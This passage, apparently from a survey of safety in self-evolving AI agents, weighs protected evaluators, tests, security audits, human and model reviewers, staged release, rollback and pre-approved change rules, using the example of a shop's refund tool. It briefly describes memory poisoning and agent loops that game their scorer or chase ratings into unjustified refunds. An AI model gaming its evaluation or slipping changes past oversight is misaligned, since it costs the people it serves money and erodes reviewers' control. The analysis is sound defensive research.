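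*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes the underlying weakness as a change in what a piece of information is allowed to do. A sentence from an email may be harmless as a record of what somebody wrote, but it becomes dangerous when an update turns it into an instruction, and more so when that instruction controls a tool. Permission to store information should therefore not include permission to act on it.

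Chen and colleagues also point out in their survey that an attack is easier to demonstrate than a recovery. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but a recovery has to remove every note, skill and rule that the agent derived from the planted text, including any skills it wrote with the help of a poisoned one. They found little evidence on repairing this derived material, or on whether an agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

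## Evidence on review, testing and rollback

A candidate change can go through several checks before it reaches users, and one bad change can show how those checks differ. Suppose an online shop's assistant handles 1,000 refund requests a week, worth €40 each on average. Its refund tool checks the order and the returned goods, and approves 600 of the requests. In the log, customers rate the assistant poorly when it refuses or asks for proof, so the loop writes a new tool that pays at once if the order exists.

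The new tool approves 900 requests. Of the 300 extra refunds, 50 go to customers the old tool had wrongly refused, and 250 go to customers who aren't entitled to one. Ratings rise and conversations get shorter, but the shop loses €10,000 a week.

| Safeguard | What it could catch or undo | How the refund tool could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator the loop cannot edit | A tool that writes its own high ratings into the log | Customers give the high ratings themselves |
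| Held-out tests | Payments for goods that never came back | The tests measure only satisfaction |
| Security scan | Refunds on other people's order numbers | The code is secure, but the refund rule is wrong |
| Human review | The missing check on returned goods | The reviewer approves without reading closely |
| Gradual release | A jump in refunds among the first customers | Nobody compares the amounts paid |
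| Rollback | The new code | The money has already gone |

### An evaluator the loop cannot edit

Preventing the loop from changing the scoring code stops the kind of cheating that Lenat saw in Eurisko. *RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this type for a group of agents that propose experiments on a recommendation system. The loop may rewrite the agents' instructions and connections, but not the scoring rules, the verifiers or the recorded traces. It runs the old and new versions three times on the same tasks, and adopts a change only if the average score rises by more than 0.05 on a five-point scale and the change passes safety checks.

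After 30 rounds, the agents completed 24 of 30 held-out tasks, compared with 18 for a simpler version of the loop. A loop can therefore make progress without access to its evaluator. The simpler version also lacked that access, so the six extra tasks came from a better search. Measuring the effect of protecting the evaluator would require a third version that could edit it.

Protecting the evaluator also preserves its flaws. If the shop scores its assistant only by customer ratings, the refund tool can earn high ratings without tampering with anything.

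### Held-out tests and the answers they use

A few tests are enough to find the fault if someone has worked out the right decision for each. A quarter of the new tool's decisions are wrong, so ten randomly chosen requests would reveal at least one error 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). Scoring requests by customer satisfaction would make the tool look better, even with ten thousand requests.

Even tests with checked answers let many faults through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that of 14,446 patches written by 39 agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stronger set called SWE-ABS. The true share of wrong patches is probably lower, because some of the stronger tests require details that are not in the bug report. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 of the supposedly wrong patches, they reclassified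 eight as correct.

Tests also have to stay in use after the loop moves on to other tasks. In the RobustSGPO experiments, each loop spent ten rounds on one family of tasks, then ten on another. By the end, average scores on the first family had fallen by 0.15 to 0.33 points, depending on the method. Every adopted change had passed its gate, but in the later rounds the gate used only the second family. The shop should keep its refund cases in the test set while the loop works on delivery questions.

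### Security scans of new tools

Tools that an agent writes for its own protection can also have security flaws. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* with EVOLVE, a system that monitors another agent. When EVOLVE encounters a new kind of risk, it can write a guardrail tool, a short program that examines the user's request and the agent's planned action and reports whether the action is dangerous. It keeps these tools in a library and merges new ones with similar old ones.

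Before a tool enters the library, a language model audits its code for ten kinds of weakness from a public catalogue, including letting outsiders run commands and storing sensitive data in plain text. The model may repair a faulty tool up to three times, and EVOLVE discards the tool if it still fails.

Before the audit, an average of over 20% of the new tools made by DeepSeek and GPT-4o had a weakness, although the instructions had told the models to avoid all ten kinds. For DeepSeek's tools in the programming tasks, the share fell from 44.8% to 8.2% after the audit.

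Both figures rely on judgments by the same kind of model, so a human check matters. Security researchers who didn't know the model's verdicts examined 360 tools from before the audit and 360 from after the repairs. They found 86 vulnerable tools in the first group (24%) and 26 in the second (7%). The model had missed 12 of the 86 and six of the 26. The audit clearly helps, but a library of several hundred tools would probably still contain some vulnerable ones.

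Yang and colleagues also compared EVOLVE with four other defences on three sets of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. The F1 score they used combines the share of dangers a system finds with the share of its alarms that are justified. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 and came first in all twelve combinations of test set and model. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the audit, because the rival systems differ from EVOLVE in many other ways. Yang and colleagues tried removing two other parts of EVOLVE but report no run without the audit.

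In a further test, GPT-4o judged 62.7% of 252 cases correctly by itself and 78.2% with the finished tools. EVOLVE had built those tools while working through the same 252 cases, so the gain may be smaller on new cases. None of the ten weaknesses in the audit covers a refund rule that is too generous.

### Human reviewers

A person who knows the shop's policy could see at once that the new tool no longer checks for returned goods. But a proposed change also influences the person who reads it. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix bugs. Some received a good machine-written patch, some received a bad one, and a control group received only the location of the bug.

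Good patches led to more correct fixes, especially for difficult bugs. Participants given bad patches did worse than those given no patches. The type of help had no significant effect on how long people took. Participants used the patches to write their own fixes rather than to approve or reject a finished change, but a bad patch could mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which reviews written by a language model shifted expert developers' attention. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. An automatic review that lists spelling mistakes in the refund tool's messages could draw attention away from the missing check.

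Reviewers also have more to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the main code. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Their more cautious estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times the baseline.

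The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without commenting, as before.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that developers merged into the main code also changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take the revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because a sharp rise in changes that visibly broke things should have led to more reverts.

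Flat revert rates are much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch mistakes. Before developers revert a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo it rather than write another fix. Nobody would revert the refund tool, for example, while its ratings were rising. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays the same, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. The company had no comparable group of changes that kept full human review, so the flat rate may reflect good AI review, fewer mistakes by newer models, or faults that had not yet surfaced.

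Thin review is also common in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. It also found that these changes got less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments.

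*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for a change understand it. Independent auditors would pick some contributions and question the people behind them, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain how the change worked, development of that part would stop until someone could. An auditor might ask the shop's staff what the refund tool does when a customer keeps the goods. Staff who had approved the tool by raising no objection would still have to explain it. The proposal still needs a trial to show whether it prevents faults.

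### Language models as reviewers

A second model can review changes when people can't read them all. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger tests and a further check of the labels. The reviewing models could read the code and run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong patches the models accepted at two settings for how much work a model does before it answers.

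| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, roughly the rate Shen and colleagues calculated for Django, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches and 91% of correct ones would lower the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17% to 9% (arithmetic). This reduction is useful, and the Opus reviews cost only about nine cents each on average, but many faults would remain.

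The figures may understate the models' performance. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks, and without those patches the benefit of higher effort is no longer statistically clear. Two of the three researchers work at a company whose software puts changes through this kind of review, though the results are not very favorable to it.

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches and their mistakes are independent, both would accept about 20%. If they accept the same wrong patches, the figure stays at 45%. A loop that uses one model to write, test and review its changes therefore probably gets less protection from those steps than it would if their mistakes were independent.

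Other tests measure whether a reviewer can find a known bug. Yang and colleagues built one, CRBugBench, from bugs that developers had found and fixed in real projects. On public projects, Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those caught later. On private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the project, the agents' performance dropped by as much as 25.5%.

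*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a lower figure, about a third of known defects for the best systems. It recommends that agents assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge. The two benchmarks use different bugs and scoring methods, so the gap doesn't measure progress between models. Both also leave out bugs that nobody has found. The refund tool would be hard for any of these reviewers to check if the shop's refund policy were in a staff handbook instead of the code.

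### Gradual release

The shop can first run the new tool in the background, recording its decisions while the old tool handles the payments. In one week the two tools would disagree on 300 requests. An employee who checked 30 of these at random would expect to find 25 unjustified refunds, and the shop would not have lost any money. But a background run can't show how customers react, because they never see the new tool's decisions.

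The next step is to give the new tool to a small random group. With 5% of customers, it would handle about 50 requests a week and waste about €500. The group's approval rate would be 90% instead of 60%, a difference of over four standard deviations, so one week would normally be enough to notice it.

Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the new tool approved 63% of requests, the shop would need about 2,100 requests in the small group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 requests a week, that would take over 40 weeks.

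The shop also has to compare the amounts refunded, because a trial that recorded only ratings would mislead it, much as OpenAI's trials of GPT-4o misled OpenAI. It should randomly assign each customer to one tool, since a customer who could get a different tool with each request would keep asking until one gave a refund. A small trial may still miss what happens once customers hear that the shop refunds everybody.

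### What rollback cannot restore

An automatic rollback like the one in MOSS would not help here, because the refund tool runs normally. Someone has to discover the loss first, and by then the tool may have run thousands of times.

After two weeks, the shop has paid out €20,000 in unjustified refunds. Reinstalling the old tool stops further losses but doesn't recover the money already in customers' bank accounts. Some customers may also have relied on messages promising them refunds. The shop can send a correction or ask for the money back, but both have their own costs, and some customers will refuse to repay.

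Changed records are also hard to reverse. Suppose the tool wrongly marked 500 orders as returned, so the stock system now lists goods that customers still have. Restoring the database from a backup made before the release would also erase two weeks of genuine orders, so the shop would have to find and correct each false entry and any purchasing decisions based on it. Deleted data is worse, because it can be recovered only from a separate copy.

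The log also needs correcting, because it still contains hundreds of ratings from delighted customers, and a loop that reads them next month may propose the same refund tool again. The shop should keep the entries as a record of what happened but mark the ratings as unfit for learning.

Most of the preparation therefore has to happen before the release. If the shop records which version took each action, it can find the affected customers. A daily limit on refunds would cap the loss, and a one-day delay before payment would leave time to cancel. For deletions, the tool could hide a record for a month before removing it. These measures make the effects of a change reversible, which an archive of old code cannot do.

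### The case for automatic adoption

Even when reviewers are good, known faults continue while a repair waits for review. Suppose a bug spoils 20 requests a day and reviewers take five days to reach the repair. The delay spoils 100 requests. If the system instead installs such repairs at once, and one in ten is wrong and breaks 50 further requests before a rollback, each repair breaks five requests on average. ClearView's developers made a similar argument for patching attacked software within minutes.

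The case for removing human review is stronger when changes are small, since each affects little and is easy to undo. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted also suggest that human review may be weaker than it looks. If tired reviewers approve nearly everything, removing them might lose little protection and would at least make it clear that nobody is checking.

This is a strong argument for repairs whose mistakes show quickly and do limited damage. It fails for the refund tool, because nobody notices the mistake for weeks and a rollback doesn't recover the money. Even a one-line edit could cause the whole loss if it deleted the check for returned goods.

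Reviewer fatigue is a better reason to send people fewer changes than to send them none. The shop could let the loop correct date formats automatically after testing, and require a person to approve anything that pays money, contacts customers, deletes data or alters the gate. Waiting before adopting a change can also improve the decision. Zhou and colleagues note that early adoption uses fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence, while later adoption allows broader validation but delays the change. For a refund rule, the broader validation is probably worth the delay.

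### Changes approved in advance

Two legal systems let people approve a range of future changes before the software makes them. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

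In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. The changes may be automatic, but they must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan might allow a program that detects irregular heartbeats to retrain on new recordings if it still meets fixed accuracy limits.

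The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original technical documentation. For many high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

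Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. A hiring assistant that learned from its own past selections would pose this risk.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

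Both sets of rules fit planned retraining better than a loop that writes new tools, because nobody can describe the new code before the loop writes it. A plan could still specify what such code may do. The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but its owners could use the same method. The loop could change how the assistant asks for proof of return, but only a person could change who gets paid.
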